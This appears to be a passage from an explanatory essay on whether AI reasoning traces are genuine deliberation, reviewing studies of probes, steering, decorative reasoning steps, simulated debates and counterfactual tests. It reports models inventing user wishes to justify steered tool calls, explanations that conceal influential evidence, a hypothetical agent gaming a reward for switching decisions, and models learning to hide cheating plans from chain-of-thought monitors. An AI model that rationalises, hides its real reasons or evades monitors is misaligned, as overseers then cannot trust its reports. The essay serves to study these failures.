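Boppana and colleagues separated out the DeepSeek-R1 responses to recall questions in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. In these responses, 2.0% of steps were reconsiderations, realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the rest. Such steps are evidence of real uncertainty, but they also appeared in the confident responses.

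The timing also varied by question type and model. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration soon after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern didn't hold on the science questions. With GPT-OSS, the written change of mind tended to come before the internal shift, so the text may sometimes help cause the shift.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* is a broader study, covering nine models and seven sets of questions. On average, the text matched whether the model had internally settled on an answer in only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model had already settled but its text still read as deliberation, and the answer didn't change during those steps.

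The paper also found that the match was often poorest in the settings where written reasoning helped most, so reasoning can improve an answer and still be a bad record of when the model reached it. This finding is hard to reconcile with *Reasoning Theater*, where text and internal belief moved together on the hard questions that needed reasoning. However, the first measure counts mismatches at single steps, while the second compares trends over a whole response.

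### The influence of each step

Even when a model's answer changes during its reasoning, many of the steps may not have contributed to the change. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, estimate how much each step contributes by slightly altering the numbers in it, asking the model for its answer at that point, and recording how the probability of its original final answer changes.

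They run this test twice. In one run, everything before the step stays as the model wrote it, so the result shows whether the answer needs the step. In the other, they also change the numbers in all the earlier steps. This shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer with little help from the rest. The score is:

TTS = (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|) / 2

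Suppose the probability of the final answer is 0.90 with a step intact and 0.70 when the step's numbers are wrong. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.20. The step's True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of the two changes, 0.20 and 0.30, which is 0.25. The score ignores the direction of each change, so a mistaken step that pulls the model away from its answer also counts as influential.

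Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning it shifts the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier work.

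These percentages probably depend on how hard the problems are. If a model is almost certain of an answer after reading the question, no step can shift the probability much.

A low score could also mislead if several steps repeat the same point, since the model can do without any one of them but not without all of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed many steps together. Removing the lowest-scoring half largely preserved accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the shortened reasoning. On MATH, its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens and it still got 88% of the problems right. (The paper describes this as a reduction of 66%, but 488 is about two-thirds of 732, so the reduction was one-third.)

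In some cases, the model's earlier steps contained errors and its later check was correct, but it still gave the wrong answer. The researchers tried to make the model use the check by steering it, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to its activations while it runs. At best, this corrected the answer in about 51% of these cases. Someone grading the text would have given credit for a correct check that the model had not used.

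### Decisions before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model decides whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, before it writes any reasoning. Probes on two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probes scored the tool-call case higher more than 90% of the time.

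The predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end in more than 80% of cases, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

To test whether the early signal affects the decision, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between cases with and without a tool call. They steered the models by adding that difference to the activations or subtracting it. At the strongest settings, with written reasoning switched on, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Steering with an equally strong but unrelated difference reversed no decisions.

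In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. The unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music. The steered model identified the same problem, but argued that setting the volume must be the correct action and set it to 100.

This kind of justification was common. On one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards tool calls reversed 62 of 100 decisions. Two language models compared the reasoning with and without steering, and classified 58 of these cases the same way. In 53 of them, the steered model invented facts, settings or wishes that the user had not expressed. In the other 5, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak argument. The analyst behind the settled memo similarly found a reason to fit the purchase.

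The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the early signal alone fixed the decision. On the same benchmark, steering towards tool calls reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when written reasoning was on, but only 29% when it was off. The text may have strengthened the steering's effect, or a longer response may have given the steering more time to work.

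*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports similar results for models answering questions. Probes predicted the final answer well on most tasks before the reasoning began, and steering reversed more than half of the answers. When steering led to a wrong answer, the model either invented false premises in its reasoning or drew an unsupported conclusion from true ones.

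### Evidence that the reasoning leaves out

Evidence can affect a model's decision even if the written reasoning doesn't show it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast events. Removing an influential source from the prompt often changed the forecast but left the written reasoning the same. Probes predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases, including cases where the reasoning concealed the source's influence.

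Forecasts were also largely fixed before the reasoning began. The researchers could recover the model's answer and its confidence from a single pass over the question. They used the spread of these early answers to decide how to handle each question, which cut the generated text by 30% to 47% without reducing accuracy.

The model was still deliberating in one sense, because a different source would have led to a different forecast, but its written reasoning was a poor record of that deliberation. The staff in Copenhagen who checked the oximeter without announcing it also did work that an observer couldn't hear. But they could have described the check if asked, whereas the model's explanation may not mention the source that mattered.

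### Debates without listeners

Some developers try to make deliberation visible by having several models debate. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave language models the profiles of Korean citizens and had them discuss policy in groups of six. Three agents started on each side, and every agent spoke once per round for three rounds. The agents gave their opinions in a private survey before the debate and after each round. The researchers switched off the models' chains of thought, so the debate was the only visible deliberation.

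In five of the six models tested, the groups ended, on average, in nearly the same place when the same agents wrote "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns, as they did in the debates. The difference was no more than half of the change that one agent switching sides would make in one group. The debates had looked successful because between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides and the agents increasingly responded to one another's arguments.

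Other agents still had a small effect. Jang and colleagues compared individual groups with their monologue versions and found a difference of 0.32 agents per group beyond what rerunning the same debate would produce. Most of it came from the one question on which the simulated citizens had initially been divided. Influences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so similar averages don't prove that the agents had no effect on one another.

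Two language models scored the debates on established measures of discussion quality. The table compares ordinary debates, run with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, to debates in which no agent changed sides.

| | Ordinary debates | Debates in which nobody changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who changed sides | 47% | 0% |
| Giving reasons (0 to 3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Appealing to the common good (0 to 2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
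| Respect (0 to 2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Responding to others (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |

People can listen carefully and keep their opinions, so the high scores on the right aren't necessarily mistakes. The monologues are stronger evidence of a problem, because they scored at least as well as the debates on reasons, the common good and respect, even though the agents had nobody to listen to. A process rubric built from those three measures would have rewarded the monologues as deliberation when no views were exchanged.

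The agents' own words had far more influence. Agents switched sides much less often when one line restated their starting position, and removing their own earlier turns before the survey restored much of the switching. In another test, agents read an argument against their current position, and 81% to 93% switched sides when the researchers labelled it as the agent's own previous turn. In every model, agents switched less often when the label named another participant than when the argument had no label.

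Jang and colleagues also built 498 agents from the survey records of South Koreans polled in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Support for finishing them barely changed during the real panel's three-day session, from 59.3% to 59.2% of those who took a side. The simulated debates shifted support by up to 18 percentage points, and all six models ended with a majority against finishing the reactors. But the simulation lacked the real session's experts and moderators. The study also didn't have people do the monologue, and people who write down arguments on their own may change their minds too.

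### Reasons to doubt the measurements

A person who already knows an answer can still reason through it honestly. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance may go through the signs to check the diagnosis or explain it to a student. Cox and colleagues accept that reasoning after the fact can be useful when the model's early belief is correct. Such reasoning is misleading when it presents a settled question as open, as in the "New World Order" example, or when it contains made-up support.

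Reasoning can be valuable even if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 90 of 100 questions, and its reasoning corrects 3 of the 10 mistakes without introducing new ones. A probe that detects the first answer will predict the final one 97 times out of 100. The reasoning has removed 30% of the errors, even though the probe's accuracy makes it look almost entirely performative.

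Another doubt is that an early probe may detect only a leaning that later reasoning could overturn. Similarly, a colleague who knows a committee member well might predict her vote before the meeting with 90% accuracy, but she may still be willing to change it. The probe may even be picking up features of the question rather than a leaning. For example, anyone who saw a request for music and a tool that only adjusts volume could guess that a sensible model wouldn't call the tool.

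Forced answers and steering partly address this objection. A forced answer shows what the model would choose at that point, and steering shows that the activations affect the choice. Neither shows that the model would have kept its early answer if its reasoning had turned up a strong argument against it.

Edited text has a different weakness, because models don't normally write reasoning full of altered numbers. A model that reasons well might notice that a number is wrong and ignore it. Zhao and colleagues' score would then count the step as decorative, even though the model had read it carefully. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and suited mainly to mathematics. Li and colleagues' reworded rankings show that editing can itself have an effect, so their comparison with neutral text needed a second control.

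Probes leave the text unchanged but may detect only a leaning toward an answer. Edits test whether the reasoning influences the answer, though they create unnatural text. Both kinds of study found reasoning that had little influence on the answer, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain all of these findings. The size of the problem is much less certain because the studies used different tasks and definitions of empty reasoning.

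### Where the empty reasoning comes from

None of this shows that rewarding visible process causes models to write empty reasoning. Li and colleagues' comparison of models at two stages of training gives a reason not to assume this. A base model has learned only to predict text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers they prefer.

Two Qwen3.5 models favoured the living thing about as often before post-training as after it. The rate rose from 28% to 32% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 33% to 37% in the 9-billion-parameter model. Both differences could be due to chance.

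The justifications changed much more. The researchers compared 305 pairs of answers in which the base model and the assistant had both chosen the living thing. A general rule about protecting people or animals was the main reason in 44% of the base models' answers and 83% of the assistants'. The base models more often exaggerated the danger to the person or animal, and they did so in 91 of the 141 pairs where the assistant relied on a rule and the base model did not.

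Post-training therefore seems to have given an existing preference a more presentable explanation. This isn't necessarily worse, since citing the rule may be more honest than citing an imaginary danger. The comparison also has limits, because the base models continued raw text while the assistants answered in a chat, and the base models' training text may already include answers written by assistants.

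*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar result for reasoning training. In matched pairs of models, this training changed the kinds of mismatch between the text and the internal answer more than it changed how often the two matched. In the largest pair, the text less often kept deliberating after the answer had settled, but contradictions became more common.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that unnecessary deliberation persists, even without a process rubric, because it doesn't reduce the reward. Developers train reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer is right, although DeepSeek-R1's reward had other parts. This encourages a model to stay on topic and get its facts right, but does little to encourage it to be brief or to reveal early that it has settled on an answer.

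A process rubric could make the problem worse by rewarding that text. The model that wrote more self-correction phrases under a rubric score fits this prediction, but counting the phrases doesn't show whether they influenced its answers. A rubric could also help if it made a model consider a risk it would otherwise have missed.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest, as future work, penalising models during training when a probe can predict their decision with high confidence before they start to reason. Such a penalty would also fall on models that are rightly confident from the start because a question is easy. A model might also learn to represent its decision in a way the probe can't detect, which would avoid the penalty without making the reasoning any more influential.

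None of these studies trained a model on a rubric that rewards listing alternatives and risks, then measured how much those lists influenced its choices. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with such a rubric and one without, and measure before and after training how much editing the listed risks changes each copy's choices. If the copy trained on the rubric listed more risks than before but its choices depended on them less, and the other copy showed no such decline, the rubric would be the likely cause.

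## Tests that separate deliberation from its appearance

Deliberation requires that different considerations could have led to a different decision. The most direct test is to alter one consideration, ask for a new decision and see whether it differs. A change is weak evidence on its own, because some decisions change for no good reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how language models explain themselves, notes that removing a comma from the input can unexpectedly change a model's output.

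### Influence beyond chance

Counterfactual influence allows for this by subtracting the changes that follow an irrelevant edit:

P(decision changes | relevant consideration altered) − P(decision changes | irrelevant detail altered)

In a hypothetical case, two AI agents review the same 100 files and choose between two suppliers in each. One supplier in every file is close to bankruptcy, and both agents list this risk in all their memos. An evaluator then rewrites the files so that the other supplier is close to bankruptcy instead, and has the agents decide again from the start. In a separate run, the evaluator changes only the suppliers' office addresses.

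| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that changed when the risk was reversed | 3 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Decisions that changed when the addresses changed | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Counterfactual influence | 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.41 − 0.02 = 0.39 |

Both agents would get full marks under a criterion that rewards naming the risk. If the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.05 for agent A and from 0.29 to 0.49 for agent B. The risk clearly influenced B's choices, while A's results are consistent with no influence.

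An agent that changed 41 decisions after the first edit and 40 after the second would also score 0.01, but its problem would be that it chose erratically. An evaluator should therefore look at both rates as well as the difference. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of each change. If B dropped a supplier after learning that it was financially sound, the change would raise B's score even though it made no sense.

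### Cases near the threshold

A strong case should survive the loss of one reason, so if moving a listed risk to the preferred supplier changes few decisions, that doesn't prove the risk was listed only for show. Suppose an agent scores suppliers in points, and moving the bankruptcy risk to its preferred supplier cuts that supplier's lead by 10 points. The decision changes only if the lead was smaller than 10 points. If leads are spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, 10% of decisions change. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 20, half do, even though the agent gives the risk the same weight.

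Agent A may therefore have had few close calls. Giving both agents the same files doesn't rule this out, because A might weigh price so heavily that hardly any of the files were close for it.

An evaluator can change a figure in steps to look for the point at which an agent's recommendation switches. In the scanner case, buying is cheaper than leasing above 3,000 scans a year, and the referral figures suggest demand of 4,000. Lowering that estimate to 3,500 shouldn't change a careful agent's recommendation, but lowering it to 2,000 probably should. The switching point also shows how much weight the agent gives to demand. The evaluator has to change the figure everywhere it appears, or the agent may rely on an unchanged copy.

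Another approach is to weaken the other reasons first. Zhao and colleagues do this with mathematical reasoning by altering every step before the one they are testing. They found the same step could have a large effect in one version of the test and a small one in the other. Similarly, a risk may determine the outcome of a hard purchasing decision even if it seems to have no influence on an easy one.

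### Asking what would change the answer

An evaluator can also ask a model what evidence would reverse its choice, then supply that evidence. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tried this with seven language models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, each model used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers then asked the model to edit the description so that it would have made the opposite prediction. They gave the edited description to the same model in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its earlier answer.

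They also collected each model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations of age and education. With these predictions, they could see where each model's answer switched and compare every proposed edit with the smallest one that would have worked.

When the models could make any edit, 97% of their edits on the income task reversed the prediction, but many were far larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million. In 46% of these cases it proposed the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an extreme edit gives readers little information about which smaller changes would have been enough.

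When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the share of edits that reversed the prediction on the income task fell to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of edits were the smallest possible. The models mostly made changes that were too small to reverse the prediction.

Unstable answers don't explain these failures. The researchers asked one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the income question in 50 wordings, and its predictions were stable except in a narrow region around the point where the answer switched. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under every wording. Decisions are most likely to change by chance in that narrow region, so an evaluator who tests close cases needs the irrelevant edit for comparison.

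The experiment shows that these models described their own thresholds badly, but not that they ignored the facts, since their predictions did depend on age and education. An agent that is wrong about what would change its mind may still be deliberating, so an evaluator learns more by supplying the evidence and checking whether the agent's conclusion changes than by asking the agent what would change it.

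An edit can also reverse a decision for a bad reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore checks whether the edited words overlap with those that people marked as the reason for the right answer, as well as whether the edit reverses the decision and how small it is. Asking a model for an explanation can affect its decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes, so it is safer to record the decision first.

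### Tracing what people look up

*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* explains that many strategies can lead to the same choice, and that people's own accounts of their thinking can be incomplete or wrong. Psychologists studying how people choose between things like apartments encountered this problem in the 1970s. A later solution was Mouselab, a computer task that hides each fact, such as the rent of one apartment, until the participant opens it, and records which facts people look at and in what order.

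*A new task format for investigating information search and organization* describes how different strategies leave different traces. People who weigh everything usually go through one option at a time and open almost all the boxes. Others compare the options on the most important attribute and stop as soon as one is better. Either strategy can be sensible. But if someone opened the boxes for only one apartment and then wrote a paragraph comparing three, that paragraph would be a false record of how they chose.

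A well-designed study has to rule out mundane explanations for what people look up. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, 40 people made 24 choices between gambles, in random order, opening boxes on a screen to see information about them. Some people might open the top box first out of habit, so the researchers used eight screen layouts and randomly assigned five people to each. Participants practised on nine trials, paid nothing to open a box and knew they could look up as much as they needed. The researchers could then compare the order of people's searches with what different theories of choice predicted.

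Such traces can show that people use evidence differently when the question changes. Many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* describes two earlier Mouselab studies in which people spent a larger share of their time on the probabilities when choosing than when naming a price. Because the effort of moving a mouse to each box can change what people look at, the later study used eye tracking. It also found that attention shifted along with the preferences.

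Researchers can put a number on attention. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* compares the time people spent looking at the carbon emissions of two options with the time they spent on the bonus money:

(time on carbon − time on bonus) / (time on carbon + time on bonus)

Someone who spends six seconds looking at the emissions figures and two looking at the bonus scores (6 − 2)/8, or 0.5. A score of −1 means the person never looked at the emissions figures and so can't have weighed them, whatever they write afterwards, but a higher score shows only that they looked.

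Employers already have a rough version of this test. A document system may record when someone first opened the quotation for leasing a scanner. If that was after the scanner was bought, it would be good evidence that the quotation played no part in the decision.

### Leanings before and after

People can write down which option they favour before they deliberate and again afterwards. If a hospital's staff often switch their preference between buying and leasing, they were probably open to persuasion. But deliberation can also confirm a first choice, so a single unchanged preference reveals little.

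Some answers also change merely because the question is asked twice. Jang and colleagues repeated their private survey without letting the simulated citizens speak in between, and 16% of the answers changed. The figure ranged from 5% to 30% across the six models. An evaluator who counts changes after a debate should subtract those that occur without one, as in the formula for counterfactual influence.

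Recording a leaning can also make it harder to change, because people tend to defend a position once they have committed to it. A private estimate, such as a 60% chance of recommending the purchase, is less of a commitment than a public vote. With a language model, researchers can avoid the problem by forcing an early answer, as Boppana and colleagues did, and then letting the original reasoning continue without that answer in it.

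### Reading without the rubric

One test for boilerplate needs only the finished documents and a reader. An evaluator can remove the names from the risk sections of ten memos, shuffle them and ask the reader to match each section to its decision. Guessing would produce about one correct match, so if the reader gets nearly all of them right, the text fits the cases.

The test catches copied risks, but not a careful rationalisation or boilerplate that a language model has tailored to the case.

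The other test is to have someone judge the decision without seeing the criteria, as the judges who assessed medical answers without a rubric did. This can expose displaced effort, but it can't show how anyone reached the decision.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the work | Steps that never happened | Private thought, and whether a step could have mattered | An observer's time |
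| Recording leanings before and after | Whether views moved | Deliberation that confirms the first choice | Little time, but people may become attached to their first view |
| Tracing what people looked up, and when | Evidence that nobody opened, or opened too late | What people made of the evidence | Cheap with existing logs, and intrusive without them |
| Altering a fact and rerunning | Reasons with no influence | Influence in cases far from the threshold | Many runs, and skill in editing |
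| Asking what would reverse the choice, then supplying it | Stated thresholds that don't hold | Real influence that the decision maker describes badly | Realistic new evidence |
| Matching text to cases | Copied boilerplate | Tailored rationalisation | A short reading task |
| Judging without the rubric | Good scores for bad decisions | How the decision came about | An expert's time |

### People can't be rerun

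Most of these tests, including the observation of surgical checklists, work on people as well as models. The main exception is altering a fact and rerunning the decision, because a hospital board can't be reset to before it read the referral figures. If its members see a second version of the file, they will remember the first and may guess what the evaluator is looking for.

Random assignment is a partial substitute. Suppose 60 analysts are randomly split into three groups of 20, and each group receives a different version of the scanner file. Seventeen analysts recommend buying when the file gives the original figure of 4,000 scans. Sixteen do when only the name of the hospital's car park is changed, and six do when the figure is 2,000. Lowering the demand figure reduced the share who recommended buying by 0.55, and changing the car park's name reduced it by 0.05, a difference of 0.50.

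This is an estimate for the group, so it can't show which analysts were deliberating. It compares totals, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. It also requires a file that many people can assess independently, which rules out most important decisions, because an organisation usually makes each one only once.

Researchers can rerun a model from the same state thousands of times with no memory of earlier runs. They can also use methods that have no human equivalent, such as deleting a step from its reasoning or reading its activations with a probe. But an agent that deals with the outside world is harder to rerun. If it asked a leasing company for a price in the first run, the evaluator needs a recording of the reply, or the second run may differ because the price has changed.

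### When the test becomes the reward

The tests are most informative when nobody has a reason to prepare for them. If an employer pays staff when their last recorded leaning differs from their first, some will write down a first leaning they don't hold.

Counterfactual influence has the same weakness. Suppose a developer rewards agents for high scores on the supplier files, and agent C learns to switch suppliers whenever it reads that one is in trouble. Agent C changes 90 decisions after the risk is reversed and 2 after the address edit, for a score of 0.88, more than twice agent B's.

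Suppose a careful buyer would have switched in only 40 of the 100 files, because the troubled supplier was still the better choice in the other 60. B switched in 36 of those 40 and in 5 of the others, so it made 9 mistakes. C switched in all 40 but also in 50 of the others, so it made 50 mistakes. C has learned to switch when a supplier is in trouble, even if that supplier is still the better choice. A better reward would count the mistakes, but then the developer must know which decisions should change. Software can calculate the right decision when comparing buying and leasing costs, but not for most of the judgments that led people to use process rubrics.

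It may be safer to reward an honest account of what influenced a decision. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to give such accounts. In one example from the paper, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then add the word "secretly" before "stayed late". The model's explanation should mention that word if adding it changes the answer, in this case to taking credit, but not otherwise.

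The model received a reward of 1 if it mentioned the insertion when the insertion had changed the answer, or left it out when it hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The insertion had changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would have been right only half the time. Other examples used hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. With training, this correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with inserted words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 with hints. Each model trained on only one kind of insertion, and the skill mostly didn't transfer to the other. The paper reports the same 0.66 and 0.61 for hints in a separate experiment, in which models only had to predict whether a hint had changed their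 answer, so one pair may be a copying mistake.

In the separate experiment, models that had learned to predict which insertions changed their answers still tended to give generic explanations, such as that the inserted word hadn't affected the decision. A model can apparently detect an influence and still leave it out of its explanation, so accurate explanations may need to be rewarded separately.

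Training could also have changed the decisions. The rewards depended on which insertions had changed the original model's answers, and the researchers didn't measure how far the model's answers drifted during training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions moving towards the old labels. The explanations also became shorter, probably because a model that writes less is less likely to mention something irrelevant. But the models didn't start copying more of the question into their explanations to be sure of mentioning the right word.

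Rewarding a process directly is less risky when empty steps are penalized. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, participants guide a spider through a web to collect rewards, and they pay a small fee for each reward they click to reveal. The researchers use these clicks to give participants feedback on their planning. Clicking for show would lower a participant's earnings. An analyst who opens another document at work usually faces no such penalty and may look diligent.

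### Hiding the reasoning from graders

A model's chain of thought can contain information that its answer leaves out, such as a plan to cheat on a task. If graders reward reasoning that looks acceptable, training may remove the mention of the plan but leave the cheating. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising such statements could have this effect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect it.

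OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be given a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. Separate monitors can still read the reasoning, as long as their assessments don't become part of the reward. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. This matters when a test reruns a task with one fact altered, because a model that notices the change might behave differently.

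Such a rule is easy to break by accident. Graders saw the chain of thought in some training of recent OpenAI models, and OpenAI investigated whether this had made the reasoning less useful to monitors. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the investigation in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI that the evidence did not point to damage. Exposure to a grader therefore doesn't always make reasoning less useful to monitors, and the harm may depend on how much of the reward a model can gain by changing what it writes.

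OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* is also fairly reassuring. It found that reinforcement learning at current scales did not seem to make models' behaviour meaningfully harder to predict from their reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and asking them follow-up questions helped further. But OpenAI was assessing its own methods, and ordinary reinforcement learning puts less pressure on the written reasoning than a grader who scores it.

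There is still a serious case for rewarding reasoning. A grader who sees only the answer gives full credit to a lucky guess, whereas rubric rewards made "miracle steps" much rarer in mathematics. Unrewarded reasoning isn't necessarily honest either. Before training, the models that Cheah and colleagues studied rarely mentioned the hints that had changed their answers, and hiding their explanations from graders would not have changed that.

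Both sides can be right, because they use the text for different purposes. A mathematics grader looks for a valid proof and can check each step, so a model can earn the reward by reasoning better. A safety monitor looks for misconduct, but if a grader penalizes mentions of misconduct, a model can avoid the penalty by not writing about it. Rewards for listing risks and alternatives are probably closer to the second case, since a grader can see the list but not whether it influenced the decision.

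A developer could separate the reasoning that monitors read from the explanation that graders score. The model would reason first, out of the graders' sight, and then write an explanation for graders to check against reruns with altered facts. The explanation would earn a reward only if it matched the model's behaviour. Habits might still spread from the graded explanation to the private reasoning, so the developer would need to keep checking whether monitors could learn anything from that reasoning.

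### Testing the scanner memos

The two scanner memos are identical, so the tests that rely on reading alone can't tell them apart. A reader who matches text to cases will find both fit equally well, and an expert who reads them without the rubric will judge them the same.

Asking what would reverse the recommendation doesn't work by itself either. Both hospitals can answer "fewer than 3,000 scans a year", because the figure is in the memo. The board learns more by supplying the evidence. If it sends back corrected referral figures that point to 2,000 scans, the staff behind the open memo will probably switch to a lease, while the analyst behind the settled memo will switch only if the board insists on the original argument.

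Each hospital's file records may also show whether the staff opened the referral figures before choosing, or whether the analyst first opened the leasing prices weeks after the purchase. A private note of each person's leaning would have been useful, but nobody can collect one afterward. The easiest check may be to ask the manufacturer for its correspondence with the hospital, since an agreement dated a month before the analyst started work would settle the question.

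If AI agents had written the memos, an evaluator could rerun them with different referral figures. Suppose the results were as follows, and changing the name of the car park had no effect on either agent:

| Scans a year in the file | Agent behind the open memo recommends buying | Agent behind the settled memo recommends buying |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 20 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 runs |
| 3,000 | 11 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 runs |
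| 2,000 | 1 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 runs |

Cutting demand to 2,000 scans gives a counterfactual influence of 0.95 for the first agent and 0 for the second. If the evaluator had tested only the figure of 3,500, both agents might have recommended buying every time, and their recommendations would not have distinguished them.

For the human memos, the timing of the tests matters more than their number. The board should send its corrected figures before it signs the contract. Once it has signed, cancellation fees could make buying the better choice even at 2,000 scans, and staff who had weighed everything honestly would then give the same answer as the analyst.
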